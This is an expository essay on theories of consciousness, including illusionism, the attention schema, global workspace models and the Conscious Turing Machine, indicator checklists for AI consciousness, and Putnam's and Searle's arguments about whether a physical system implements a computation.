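Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares theories of experience to three responses to a performer who seems to bend a spoon by thought alone. We can accept the power and revise physics to make room for it, accept it but explain it by a known force such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. Radical realists take the first approach. They think experience is real and that explaining it will take something new, such as an extra basic property of nature. Conservative realists take the second, and think experience is real but ordinary brain science can explain it. Illusionists take the third. They think experience only seems to exist, and they look for whatever makes it seem so. If they are right, nobody will find the ingredient that separates the aching creature from the draughts program, because no creature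 has an ache of the kind we imagine.

### What illusionists deny and what they keep

Suppose a dentist drills a woman's tooth without anaesthetic. Her nerves signal damage, she grips the chair, she can think of nothing else, and she will dread her next appointment. Illusionists accept all of this, and also that she is aware of her state. They deny only that the state has a further quality, the raw hurtfulness she seems to find when she attends to it. Philosophers describe this quality as simple, private and impossible to put into words. Illusionists think her brain misrepresents a complicated physical state as having this simple quality.

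Many physicalists hold a milder view, which Frankish calls weak illusionism. They say that the hurtfulness of pain is real but isn't private or indescribable. Frankish defends strong illusionism, which denies that there is any such quality. He doubts that the weak version is stable, because it is hard to say what is left of the hurtfulness if it isn't private, simple or indescribable.

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett, the best-known illusionist, compared experience to a computer desktop. The folders on the screen correspond only loosely to anything inside the machine, but they let us control it without knowing how it works. Dennett added that the brain has no inner screen or viewer, and that the illusion consists in what we judge and say about ourselves. He also imagined a tribe that believes in a forest god called Feenoman. Anthropologists can record everything the tribe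 believes about Feenoman without deciding whether he exists, and Dennett wanted scientists to treat our descriptions of our own experience the same way.

Frankish does not think he is denying that the woman in the chair is in pain. He says there is something it is like to be her, in the sense that she represents her own states to herself, and that having an inner life consists in this. He thinks we should understand everyday talk about how things feel the way we understand someone who leaves *King Lear* saying that Lear's anguish was heartbreaking. That person isn't talking about the actor's gestures, and hasn't made a mistake either.

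Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, objects that this makes strong illusionism sound milder than it is. In ordinary English, to feel pain is to experience it, so he thinks a strong illusionist should say openly that people register damage and try to stop it but never feel pain. The two disagree partly about words, since both would say that the woman is in a state she badly wants to end.

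### Graziano's attention schema

Illusionists must explain how people come to judge that their experiences have felt qualities when none do. Frankish calls this the illusion problem. The explanation can't rely on an inner representation that is itself felt, since that would bring back the felt qualities it was meant to explain away. It should also explain why the illusion persists in people who don't believe it, as a straight stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

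The most developed proposal comes from the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano. His *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024) starts with a man called Bob, who closes his eyes and describes his right arm. Bob can say that it has a joint in the middle and is up in the air, but he can't describe its muscles or blood vessels. He is relying on a simplified model that his brain keeps to control the arm. The model usually follows the real arm, though it may persist after an amputation as a phantom limb. Graziano thinks something similar happens when Bob looks at an apple.

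1. Signals in Bob's brain compete, and those from the apple win. They grow stronger and have more influence on the rest of his brain. This is attention.
2. To control his attention, his brain keeps a simplified model of it, the attention schema. The model leaves out neurons and competing signals, because it can do its job without them. It depicts something more like a mind taking hold of the apple, with no moving parts.
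3. The schema feeds into the networks Bob thinks with, alongside a visual model of the apple. He concludes that there is an apple and that he has an inner awareness of it.
4. His speech networks turn this conclusion into words.

The second step explains why the awareness seems inexplicable. Bob can find no mechanism behind it because the schema leaves the mechanism out, and if he introspects more carefully, he only consults the same schema again.

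Graziano chose attention because it can physically affect neurons, roughly resembles what people describe, and nearly always rises and falls with what they report. A driver who says he was not conscious of a road sign was almost certainly not attending to it. Experimenters can, with some difficulty, separate attention from reported experience, so the match isn't perfect. Graziano does not go as far as strong illusionism, because he thinks evolution is unlikely to have built a model of nothing. He prefers to call experience a caricature of something real.

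Simple programs can have an attention schema. Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained an artificial agent to catch a ball with a paddle in a noisy scene, and compared versions with and without a built-in record of where its attention was. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) describes a follow-up in which an agent without a built-in schema learned by itself to use spare resources to track its attention better. These experiments support the claim that a schema helps with control, but they don't test the third step, because an agent that only moves a paddle never draws conclusions about its inner life.

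The simplest system that could share our illusion would therefore need attention, a schema of that attention, and some way of forming judgements from the schema. It would not need to choose between bodily actions, so one of Strawson's Weather Watchers could qualify. But a schema is useful because it helps a system control its attention, and deciding what to attend to is close to choosing.

### McDermott's robot

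The computer scientist Drew McDermott built choice into his account of consciousness from the start. In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, he imagines a robot next to a bomb with a lit fuse. The robot predicts events using a model of the world that includes itself. It can't treat its own next move as settled, because that move depends on the prediction it is still making. It can conclude only that it will be destroyed if it stays and survive if it rolls away. It therefore has to mark itself in the model as exempt from causal laws, and McDermott thinks our sense of free will consists of this.

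He explains the look of colours in a similar way. Suppose the robot measures colour with three filters, and gets readings of (20, 70, 15) for a leaf, (25, 75, 20) for a lime and (70, 25, 15) for a brick. A comparison system works out the distances between them, about 9 from leaf to lime and 67 from leaf to brick, and sends only these distances to the part of the robot that speaks. That part doesn't receive the filter readings, so if we ask the robot why it calls both the leaf and the lime green, it can say only that they look alike, and that the likeness is plain to see but can't be analysed further, much like people talking about green.

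The reasons for a value also have to end somewhere. A robot searching a burning house for a baby can explain that it took one corridor because it had less fire, but if we ask why it dislikes extreme heat, it can only say that heat is bad, with no further reason.

McDermott says a system has virtual consciousness if it depends on a model of itself in which perceptions have unanalysable qualities, some states are bad in themselves, and its own decisions are exempt from causal laws. He claims that virtual consciousness is real consciousness, but admits that the evidence doesn't exist yet and would have to come from a future brain science that traced all our reports of sensation to such a model. He denies that his view abolishes experience, just as explaining life by chemistry doesn't imply that nothing is alive. Frankish suspects that theories of this kind are unacknowledged forms of illusionism.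 He thinks they are plausible because a system built that way would *judge* that its states had felt qualities, but this doesn't show that they would have any.

### Can pain be an illusion?

Many people object that an illusion of pain would itself hurt. A straight stick can look bent, but a tooth that seems to hurt does hurt. The philosopher John Searle said that where consciousness is concerned, "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

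Frankish replies that "seems" is ambiguous. If seeming to be in pain means being in a state that feels like pain, then it hurts, but illusionists say only that the brain represents itself as being in such a state, and a representation can be false. McDermott points out that a representation need not have the properties of what it represents, just as a book about Godzilla need not be taller than a building. Frankish also rejects the objection that a brain can represent a painful feel only by using something that has that feel. Putting iron filings into a representation would not make it represent iron, and he thinks that putting a feel into one would not help it represent that feel.

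Chalmers, who is a realist, agrees that strong illusionism is coherent. People tend to judge wrongly that they see in detail across their whole visual field. This false judgement doesn't need an experience of its own, and illusionists extend the point to every experience. Chalmers still thinks the view is false, because people sometimes feel pain and strong illusionism implies that they never do.

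An illusionist can answer that the theory predicts people will find this obvious. Chalmers replies that his evidence is the pain itself, not the fact that he finds it obvious. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, considers this question-begging, since the dispute is about whether we have the feel or only a powerful impression of it. The objection therefore doesn't show that illusionists contradict themselves, and we have to compare how sure we are of our own pain with how good the reasons are for doubting it.

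### The argument from reports

The main reason for doubt comes from what people say. Chalmers's meta-problem is the problem of explaining why we think that experience is so hard to explain. Saying "I can't see how this feeling could be physical" is a piece of behaviour, so the meta-problem is one of the easy problems, even though it is about the hard one. If it has a physical solution, it threatens some candidates for the ingredient:

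1. Physical causes are enough to explain everything we say and judge about experience.
2. The proposed ingredient is not one of those causes, and they are not made of it.
3. We would therefore say and judge the same things if it were missing.
4. So our judgements give us no reason to believe in it, and if they are correct, that is a coincidence.

Similarly, if weather balloons explained every reported UFO, the reports would no longer be evidence of alien spacecraft. Graziano adds that having something in your brain isn't enough to make you talk about it. Your brain has an intricate pattern of blood flow, but you can't report it because nothing passes information about it to the networks you think and speak with. If experience is something extra that the brain produces, it too would have to act on neurons before anyone could mention it.

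The economist Robin Hanson gives a version based on probability on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He thinks that physicists already understand the matter in brains well enough to leave no room for a new force. He also thinks that for any brain that feels, we can imagine a zombie counterpart. Let F mean that a brain feels, and let B be its complete physical state, including its memories and its sincere claims to feel. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives

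P(F | B) / P(not F | B) = [P(B | F) / P(B | not F)] × [P(F) / P(not F)]

On Hanson's assumptions, B is equally likely whether or not the brain feels, so the first bracket on the right equals 1. If the odds that the brain feels were 4 to 1 before we examined it, they are still 4 to 1 afterwards. The brain can't judge this any better than we can, because any evidence it could use is already part of B.

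Hanson thinks there is a fact about which systems feel, but that we can only guess at it by asking which rule would be simplest. The known laws of physics are simple and local, so he prefers the rule that any system whose brain works out what it would feel, if it felt anything, does feel it. He describes this as close to panpsychism. A reader replied that it sounds more like computational functionalism, since electrons don't work anything out.

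### Replies to the argument

Both of the main replies reject the second premise. The simpler one is that experience is among the physical causes, just as temperature makes a thermometer rise even if a physicist explains the rise only in terms of molecules. If experience is one of the brain processes that lead us to talk about it, our reports are about something real. The philosopher David Papineau defends this kind of answer in his *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, and complains that Chalmers sidelines what many people see as the obvious view. Its drawback is that it leaves the explanatory gap open. Frankish says some may prefer "an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality".

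Chalmers prefers to reply that physics describes what physical causes do, but arguably not what they are in themselves, and that they might be experience. Experience would then help to produce every report we make about it. He concedes that this doesn't entirely remove the coincidence. The structure of the brain's processes seems to explain our reports whatever the physical causes are in themselves, so it still seems lucky that they are experience.

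He has also argued that we don't need a causal link to our experiences to know about them, because we are directly acquainted with them. Frankish objects that we have to represent an experience to say or remember anything about it, and that we would then lose the certainty acquaintance is supposed to give. Even Joseph Levine, who favours acquaintance, says in *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) that it is unclear how acquaintance can supply data for a theory.

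Solving the meta-problem may therefore not settle the larger dispute. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that each of the main positions can explain our reports, and that we can't tell which explanation is correct. The argument still counts against an ingredient that has no effects. Anyone who claims to have found the ingredient should be able to explain how it contributes to what people say about it.

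It is also unclear how many people have the puzzling intuition. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2010) found that people without philosophical training were much more willing to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain, and concluded that such people have no single concept that covers both. *No Problem* (2019) extends this work across cultures and argues that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is not widespread. Chalmers replies to the earlier study that "see" also has a meaning that involves no feeling, and a robot could see in that sense. If the intuition turns out to be local, illusionists who think that evolution built it into every human brain will have an explanation that predicts it in people who lack it.

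### Experience without a sharp edge

Brian Tomasik, whose Reducing Suffering essay compared conscious minds to tables, denies that there is a separate ingredient for a different reason. He thinks "conscious" names a cluster of similar things, with people near the centre and other systems further out the less they resemble us. Nothing is infinitely far from the centre, so even a rock has a degree of consciousness slightly above zero, though Tomasik thinks the amount is probably small enough to ignore. On this view, no property can be "present exactly when experience is", because in some cases there is no exact answer to whether experience is present.

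The view that there is only a cluster differs from illusionism, although Tomasik draws on Dennett. Illusionists say that introspection misleads us about what our states are like, but they could still draw quite a sharp line between brains that produce the illusion and brains that don't. Someone who believes only in the cluster can accept that people feel pain while denying that there is always a fact about whether something else does.

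A friend of Tomasik's objected that he knows what pain is because he can point inwards and say that *this* is what he means by it. Tomasik answers that we can define "electron" by pointing at one electron because all electrons are identical, whereas no two minds are. But things that differ in most ways can still share a property exactly, as when a cup of tea and a hot-water bottle have the same temperature. Minds could also share a property in this way, and whether they do is the question at issue.

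Pain also seems to lack the borderline cases that tables have, since even a faint pain is definitely a pain. *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* cites some experiments in which people became aware of a stimulus suddenly and others in which they became aware of it gradually. But even the gradual cases show only that an experience can be dim or partial, not that a creature can be halfway between feeling something and feeling nothing.

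Strong illusionists and Tomasik treat simple systems differently. A strong illusionist says that an insect limping away from whatever injured it feels no pain, and that we don't either. We can still investigate whether the insect's brain represents its own states as having an indescribable feel. If it only registers damage and flees, the insect doesn't share our illusion, though that doesn't settle whether we should care about its injuries. Tomasik also asks whether the insect models its own distress, but he treats this as one similarity to us among many, and thinks we then have to decide how much similarity should matter to us.

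Tomasik also considers a short program that defines an "organism" and sets its pleasure to "infinity". He thinks it may have no value, and an illusionist would add that it has no model of itself to be misled by. A chatbot that talks about its inner life is harder to judge. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that language models arguably have an attention mechanism already. If a language model also had a model of that attention and reported a mind focusing on your words, on Graziano's theory it would be describing itself much as Bob does. But a program trained on human writing could produce the same report by imitation, so we would need to look inside it to find out whether the report came from a model of attention.

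## Naming the computation

If experience is a computation, someone should be able to write it down, as Block did with the parity detector. Most of the leading candidates come from researchers who wanted to explain why only some of the brain's work is conscious. Some of their theories imply that the man who notices Block's pneumatic drill only at noon didn't experience the noise until it reached the rest of his mind, while one allows that he experienced it all along.

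### The global workspace

In 1988 the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, which compares the mind to a theatre. The audience consists of specialised processes, such as vision, memory and speech, that work unconsciously and in parallel. They compete to put information on a small stage, and the whole audience receives whatever gets there. Baars held that we are conscious of what is on the stage. On this theory, the man's hearing processes the sound of the drill all morning, but he becomes conscious of it only when it reaches the stage.

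*AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) formally sets out an unusually exact version, the Conscious Turing Machine. It has many processors (2²⁴, or about 17 million, in the standard design) and a stage that holds one message at a time. On every clock tick, each processor submits a message with a short content and a value. The size of the value shows how much the message matters, and its sign shows whether the news is good or bad.

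The messages then enter a knockout tournament. Each message starts with a weight equal to the size of its value. When two messages with weights a and b meet, the first wins with probability a/(a + b). The winner adds the loser's weight to its own and moves up to the next round. Here is a round with four messages.

| Message | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel is low | −6 | 6 |
| There is an apple | +2 | 2 |
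| What is her name? | +1 | 1 |
| The knee is grazed | −3 | 3 |

Suppose the fuel message competes with the apple message, and the name message competes with the knee message. The fuel message wins its match with probability 6/8, and whichever message wins that match advances with a weight of 8. The knee message wins its match with probability 3/4, and the winner there advances with a weight of 4. In the final, the message with a weight of 8 wins with probability 8/12, so the fuel message reaches the stage with probability 6/8 × 8/12 = 1/2. The same method gives 1/6 for the apple, 1/12 for the name and 1/4 for the knee.

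Each of these chances is the message's share of the total weight of 12. Blum and Blum prove that this always holds under their rule, so the chances don't depend on which messages meet first. If winners kept only their own weight, the fuel message's chance would be about 54 per cent in this draw, but 60 per cent if it met the name first.

A further setting, d, gives more weight to good news or to bad news. A message's weight becomes the size of its value plus d times the value itself. With d = 0.5, the fuel message and the apple both weigh 3, and each has a one in three chance of winning. Blum and Blum call the machine manic when d = 1, because bad news then weighs nothing and can't win while there is any good news.

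One tick after the final, all the processors receive the winning message at once. Blum and Blum call this conscious attention. The broadcast includes the sum of all the values submitted, here −6, so every processor can work out the general mood. If the message's own value is large enough, each processor has to look up what the message means, and if that value is negative, each must spend as much time as it can making it less negative.

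Over time the machine also relies less on the stage. If "What is her name?" wins one tick and "It begins with T" wins the next, the machine creates a permanent link between the two processors that sent those messages. The processors can then exchange messages without a broadcast. Blum and Blum use this to explain why someone learning to ride a bicycle needs conscious attention at first but very little later.

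### Choice with and without the broadcast

The links give the machine a form of blindsight. If its vision processor can't get messages onto the stage, visual information can still reach the motor processors along old links, so the machine could avoid a chair without paying conscious attention to it. Blum and Blum add that a machine whose broadcasts stopped after it had formed its links would carry on as an "unconscious zombie". If their theory is right, much choosing can happen without experience.

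Experience also seems possible without choice. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2022) treats dreams as important because the machine it describes can have them with no input or output. The machine's tournament selects a message by tossing coins and does not compare available actions, so a machine with nothing to decide could still hold a tournament and broadcast the result. However, the processors' task of reducing negative values would have little point in a machine that could do nothing about them.

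### Why a broadcast might be felt

Many philosophers think global workspace theory explains only what Block calls access consciousness, which leaves it unclear why broadcasting information should feel like anything. Some supporters reply that availability to the whole system is central to what we mean by conscious experience.

Blum and Blum deal with the question by adding two axioms. The first is that a broadcast received by all the processors together evokes a unitary experience in the machine. The second is that when they all look up the message's meaning, this evokes a particular subjective experience, whose strength and pleasantness depend on the message's value. They then prove that the machine has unified subjective experiences. The proof takes two sentences because the axioms already contain the conclusion. The mathematics shows which message wins but gives no independent reason to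 think the machine experiences it.

Blum and Blum also offer other reasons. The machine builds a model of the world that includes itself, and in time it labels that self as conscious and broadcasts the label. This resembles Graziano's attention schema. In the earlier paper, they conclude only that the machine has the feeling that it is conscious, "not that it is conscious". In the later one, they also say what feeling is for. People with pain asymbolia recognise a pain but don't mind it, and so fail to protect themselves. Blum and Blum think that a machine that knew about damage without suffering would also fail to protect itself.

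But in their machine, a rule forces the processors to work on bad news and would do so whether or not the machine felt anything. Blum and Blum could answer that being forced to drop everything *is* suffering. That would be an identity claim, like Solms and colleagues' claim that affect is changing confidence, and it would need the same kind of support. The model does make one prediction about patients, which is that there are two kinds of pain asymbolia, one in which the brain fails to label the damage as painful and one in which it fails to label the pain as the patient's own.

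### Representing one's own state

At noon the man can also think "I am hearing a drill". According to higher-order theories, a thought of this kind makes the hearing conscious. The philosopher David Rosenthal, who has defended the best-known version since the 1980s, holds that a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought that they are in it. On this view, someone might see an apple unconsciously, and the seeing becomes conscious when they also represent themselves as seeing it.

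A program could do this with two registers, or storage places. The first holds what the system detects, such as RED. A routine reads it and writes "I am seeing RED" to the second. The simplest system to qualify might be a one-pixel camera with a status register. It would have no actions to compare, so the operation doesn't require choice.

Rosenthal bases his claim that the operation yields experience on what it is for a state to be conscious. If you are in no way aware of being in a state, he argues, the state isn't conscious, so your awareness of it must be what makes it conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* sets out the usual objection. If the thought that makes you aware of the state also has to be conscious, it needs a further thought about it, and so on without end. If it doesn't, an unconscious thought somehow makes another state conscious. Rosenthal accepts that the thought is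 normally unconscious. In his view, a state's being conscious just is the person's being aware of it, so the thought doesn't need any consciousness of its own to pass on.

What happens when the registers disagree is less clear. If the first holds GREEN and the second holds "I am seeing RED", Rosenthal thinks it would be for the person as if they were seeing red. But then the self-description alone determines what the experience is like. An illusionist could accept this, since illusionists think experience amounts to a false description of oneself. Someone who thinks the redness is real needs a further reason to believe that the description produces it.

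### Feedback in the senses

When you look at something, signals first travel up through the visual cortex, from areas that pick out edges to areas that recognise objects. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, this first sweep is unconscious. Experience begins when the higher areas send signals back to the lower ones and the loop binds colour, shape and movement into a single scene. Lamme thinks that experience needs neither a broadcast nor a thought about oneself.

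Two units are enough to program such a loop:

low = input + 0.5 × high

high = 0.5 × low

With an input of 1, the first sweep sets the low unit to 1 and the high unit to 0.5. The feedback then raises the low unit to 1.25, which raises the high unit to 0.625, and the pair settles at about 1.33 and 0.67 without either unit choosing anything. Lamme was describing the cortex, not a pair of equations, but anyone who names feedback as the basic ingredient of experience has to explain what else the cortex adds.

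On Lamme's view, the man may have been hearing the drill all morning, as Block thought, because the loops in his auditory cortex could run without a broadcast. The theory therefore appeals to people who think a workspace explains only access. Some of the evidence for it comes from masking, in which a second image follows the first so quickly that people often report seeing only the second. In monkeys, masking can remove the later activity that Lamme attributes to feedback while leaving the first sweep intact. But this shows only that feedback accompanies reported experience. We can't learn from the experiment whether anyone feels anything when there is feedback but no report, which is where the theory differs most from its rivals. Feedback is also found throughout the brain, including in circuits that researchers don't associate with experience.

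### The beautiful loop

Ruben Laukkonen, Karl Friston and Shamil Chandaria (2025) propose a loop that takes in the whole system. They start from predictive processing, the theory that a brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when it is wrong. How far it corrects the guess depends on how reliable it takes the signals to be:

new estimate = (p × expected + s × sensed) / (p + s)

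where p is the weight on the expectation and s the weight on the senses. If you expect a friend to be 20 metres away and your eyes suggest 28, weights of 3 and 1 give an estimate of 22. If it is getting dark and you trust your eyes less, weights of 7 and 1 give 21.

Many such estimates compete to join a single model of the world, which includes a model of oneself. The theory's defining step feeds the finished model back into the system as an input. The system uses it to predict how reliable all its estimates will be, and resets the weights everywhere at once. Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria call the part that does this a hyper-model. They think experience arises when the system both contains the model and knows it, a property they call epistemic depth.

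A small program could carry out at least the basic operation. A robot lawnmower could combine its estimates of its position and charge into one picture, use that picture to predict which sensor to trust next, and adjust the weight it gives each estimate. It could do this even if it were bolted to the floor and had nothing to decide. In predictive processing, however, setting these weights is how a system directs its attention, which some theorists call a mental action. Whether the operation can run without choice depends on whether adjusting attention by a formula counts as choosing.

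The argument that the loop is felt depends mostly on the word "known". A system can know its own model in the sense that it can use the model as an input, as the mower does, or in the sense that someone is aware of the model. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, which Laukkonen and Chandaria co-wrote, compares the loop to hearing your own voice and to microphone feedback. Both are loops, but a person hearing their own voice is aware of it, while a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker presumably isn't. The theory needs to explain this difference without mentioning experience.

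### Breaking redness into something simpler

These theories address when a state is conscious, but explain less about why one state is like seeing red and another like smelling coffee. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett asks whether such qualities are basic building blocks of the world or can be broken down into something simpler. In *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), he answers that they are "tapestries of valence", where valence means attraction to something or repulsion from it.

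A single cell may simply move towards food and away from poison. In a larger organism, huge numbers of cells respond at once, some attracted and some repelled to different degrees, and their responses form a pattern. Bennett thinks that such patterns classify whatever causes them, and that redness is one of these patterns. Even ten cells that could each only be attracted or repelled could form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns.

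A pattern like this could explain how an animal tells red from green and why the two matter to it differently. It doesn't yet explain why seeing either one feels like anything. If attraction means only that a cell moves towards something, a thermostat's heater and a compass needle do something similar, and a thousand small pushes and pulls might add up to only a large, complicated push. If attraction means that the cell *likes* the thing, the basic ingredient is already a feeling. The theory would then usefully explain how rich experiences grow out of simple ones, but it wouldn't explain the simple ones.

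Bennett thinks that valence alone isn't enough and that experience begins when a system has a "first-order self", which, roughly, lets it distinguish the changes it causes from those that would have happened anyway. A fly needs this to tell whether the room is moving or its own head has turned. A second-order self, which includes a picture of how others see the system, makes the system's states available for communication. Bennett thinks a system needs a first-order self to adapt as well as we do, so he concludes that zombies are impossible.

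This makes experience hard to separate from choice. The creature that only aches never acts, so it would have no changes of its own to recognise and could not develop a first-order self. It is less clear that having a first-order self adds feeling. Blum and Blum's machine also learns what belongs to it, by moving a leg in its model and checking whether the real leg moves. An engineer could program that check into a robot arm without settling whether the arm feels anything. Bennett has not built a conscious machine, which he says would have been "overkill for a thesis". His experiments show that a learning rule of his generalises better than a preference for simple rules does, which is evidence about how systems adapt but not about whether they feel anything.

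### Programs that seem too small

The camera and the pair of equations seem far too simple to feel anything. In *Consciousness & the small network argument* (2007), Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner argued that many models of consciousness, taken literally, apply to networks of only a handful of nerve cells, and that hardly anyone would call such a network conscious.

The workspace is open to the same objection. The number of processors in the Conscious Turing Machine is a free parameter, and its tournament works with two. A newborn machine starts with no language and a blank model of the world, yet by the second axiom it has a "primal" experience as soon as its processors receive an empty message. A programmer could write a program in which two routines each submit a number, a weighted coin toss picks the winner, and the winner is sent back to both.

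One reply is to accept that even a tiny network has experience. We have never been one, so our intuition that it has no experience may be weak evidence. Blum and Blum also think consciousness comes in degrees, and a very small program might have very little of it. This reply is consistent, but it removes one of the few ways to tell that a theory is wrong, and it implies that a great deal of ordinary software has experience.

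Most theorists would rather add conditions. Blum and Blum say they can't see how to do without a model of the world, and Rosenthal would say that a status register isn't a thought. But a world model can be tiny, with one entry for the machine and one for everything else, so the theorist has to say how rich it must be and why. It is hard to decide how much detail to require, which the philosopher Henry Shevlin calls the specificity problem. Scientists developed the theories by studying humans and other mammals, and the theories don't specify which features of the human case are essential. If we require all of them, only humans qualify, but if we require almost none, the coin-tossing program does too.

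A more modest reply is that the theories were only meant to explain why *some* states are conscious in a creature already capable of experience. A broadcast would then be like a light switch, which controls the lamp only if the house has electricity. On this reading, which may be what many neuroscientists had in mind, a small program could have a broadcast without being conscious. But then the theories don't identify what makes a creature capable of experience, which is the basic ingredient in question.

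### From theories to a checklist

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues asked what each of several theories of consciousness would require of a machine, and drew up fourteen "indicator properties". They did not try to decide which theory is right. The table below paraphrases the properties.

| Source | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | feedback in the input modules; organised, integrated perceptions |
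| Global workspace | specialised modules working in parallel; a workspace with limited capacity; broadcast to all modules; attention that depends on the system's state and can call on modules in turn |
| Higher-order theories | perception that is generative, top-down or noisy; monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise; beliefs and actions guided by that monitoring; coding that places qualities nearer to or further from one another |
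| Attention schema | a model that predicts and helps to control attention |
| Predictive processing | input modules that use predictive coding |
| Agency and embodiment | learning from feedback to pursue goals, especially competing ones; a model of how the system's outputs affect its inputs |

An assessor looks inside the system for each property, so a chatbot gets no credit for imitating human conversation. The more properties a system has, the stronger a candidate it is for consciousness. Butlin, Long and colleagues put more weight on degrees of confidence in their 2025 update, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*. How much an indicator raises or lowers our confidence that a system is conscious should depend on how much we trust the theory behind that indicator.

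The list assumes computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for experience. Butlin, Long and colleagues adopted this view as a working hypothesis. If it is false, a machine could have all fourteen properties and feel nothing. The list also assumes that at least some of the theories are roughly right, and that the properties they link to experience in humans would also indicate experience in a machine.

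The list of indicators doesn't separate experience from choice either. One indicator is pursuing competing goals, and one of the higher-order indicators also requires the system to select actions. A capable robot that felt nothing would therefore score higher on both than the creature that only aches. That is reasonable if choosing is evidence of feeling, but then the list can't be used as evidence that the two go together.

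### At which level does experience depend?

*From cacophony to hierarchy* puts these assumptions in order by asking how much detail about a system we need before we can tell what it experiences. Two parity detectors might give the same answers, although one keeps a running state and the other stores every digit and counts the 1s at the end. Described by their behaviour, they are the same. Described by their computations, they differ. The paper distinguishes five levels, from coarse to fine:

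1. Behaviour, or which inputs lead to which outputs.
2. Computation, or the steps that lead from one to the other.
3. Causal structure, or how the physical parts act on one another.
4. The organism, including how it keeps itself alive.
5. The organism together with its surroundings.

The critical level for a theory is the coarsest one that still includes everything relevant to experience. Most computational functionalists choose the second level, and the list of indicators belongs there too. A theory's level can depend on how it is interpreted. Recurrent processing theory belongs at the second level if feedback matters as a pattern of information, but at the third if it matters as physical parts acting on one another. Blum and Blum call experience computational but deny that an ordinary computer simulating their machine would have the machine's feeling of consciousness, because the processors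 would no longer receive the broadcast simultaneously. That seems to put their ingredient at the third level.

The paper turns this ordering into a calculation. For each level, an assessor estimates the probability that a system has the organisation that would matter there, and then averages the results according to how likely each level is to be the critical one:

P(conscious) = Σ w(L) × p(L)

Suppose two people agree on every fact about a chatbot, and both give it a 50 per cent chance of having the right computation and a 2 per cent chance of having what any of the finer levels requires. One puts 70 per cent of their confidence in the computational level and 30 per cent in the finer ones, and arrives at an overall probability of about 36 per cent. The other puts 10 per cent in the computational level and 90 per cent in the finer ones, and arrives at about 7 per cent.

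When the paper applies the method to real cases, a human scores 1.00 and a thermostat 0.00, however the assessor weights the levels. The thermostat is an easy test because nobody designed it to meet the indicators. A short program written to meet as many as possible would be a harder test. Current language models score from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how the assessor reads the evidence and weights the levels. The paper presents this range as a measure of how much the assumptions matter, not as an estimate of how likely the models are to be conscious.

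## Checking that a computation is really there in the physical system

An assessor who gives a chatbot a 50 per cent chance of having the right computation assumes that there is a fact about which computations the chatbot performs. But the table for the parity detector uses the labels S1, S2, 1 and 0, while the machine itself contains only relays and voltages. Philosophers use the word "implementation" for the relation between the table and the machine. Someone has to say which voltages count as S1, and if any choice will do, the computation depends partly on the observer. A toothache doesn't depend on how anyone labels the patient's neurons, so if computations depend on labels, experience can't be a computation.

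### A clock that runs a program

Hilary Putnam helped found computational functionalism but later turned against it. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he claimed to prove that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, meaning any machine that a finite table of states can describe.

A clock is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose it passes through four states between noon and one o'clock, and we want it to run an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, as the parity detector does when every input is a 1.

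| Time | State of the clock | First grouping | Second grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | c1 | A | A |
| 12:15 | c2 | B | B |
| 12:30 | c3 | A | B |
| 12:45 | c4 | B | B |

In the first grouping, A means "c1 or c3" and B means "c2 or c4". Until the hour is up, the clock alternates between A and B, as the automaton requires. Under the second grouping, the same clock runs a different automaton, which moves from A to B and stays there.

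Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes Putnam's argument that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. Putnam argued that ordinary objects constantly receive electromagnetic and gravitational signals from their surroundings, so they are never in the same exact state twice. Even a rock therefore passes through a long series of distinct states, which we can group to match the states of any finite automaton. If an hour of someone's mental life consists in going through the states of some automaton, the rock can go through them too. Putnam concluded that running the automaton isn't enough for a mind, since otherwise the rock would have one.

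A rock lacks a computer's inputs and outputs, so Putnam made a weaker claim about automata that have them. He held that any system that gives the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for those inputs. For example, two programs might both print 0 whatever number you type, but one does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. On Putnam's argument, a machine built to run the first program also runs the second. A system's inner workings would then make no difference to which computation it performs, so a theory of inner computation would become a theory of behaviour.

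John Searle reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) and in a book two years later. He said that the wall behind him implements WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the structure of the program. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". He thought it trivial that we can describe the brain in computational terms, since we can describe almost anything that way. He also thought nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question of whether the brain is intrinsically a computer.

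### What the clock would have done

Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if it would also make the right transitions in circumstances that don't arise. The parity detector in state S1 would have stayed in S1 if the input had been 0, but the clock moves to its next state whatever the input is. Putnam's rock has the further problem that its states followed one another as they did only because of the conditions that day, and a gust of wind might have changed the sequence.

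Chalmers then looked for ways around his own reply. A reliable clock goes through its states in order despite disturbances such as wind. A dial, which stays wherever someone sets it, adds unused states that can stand for the rows of the table that the actual run never reaches. He proved that anything containing a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, and most physical systems probably contain both. He concluded that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

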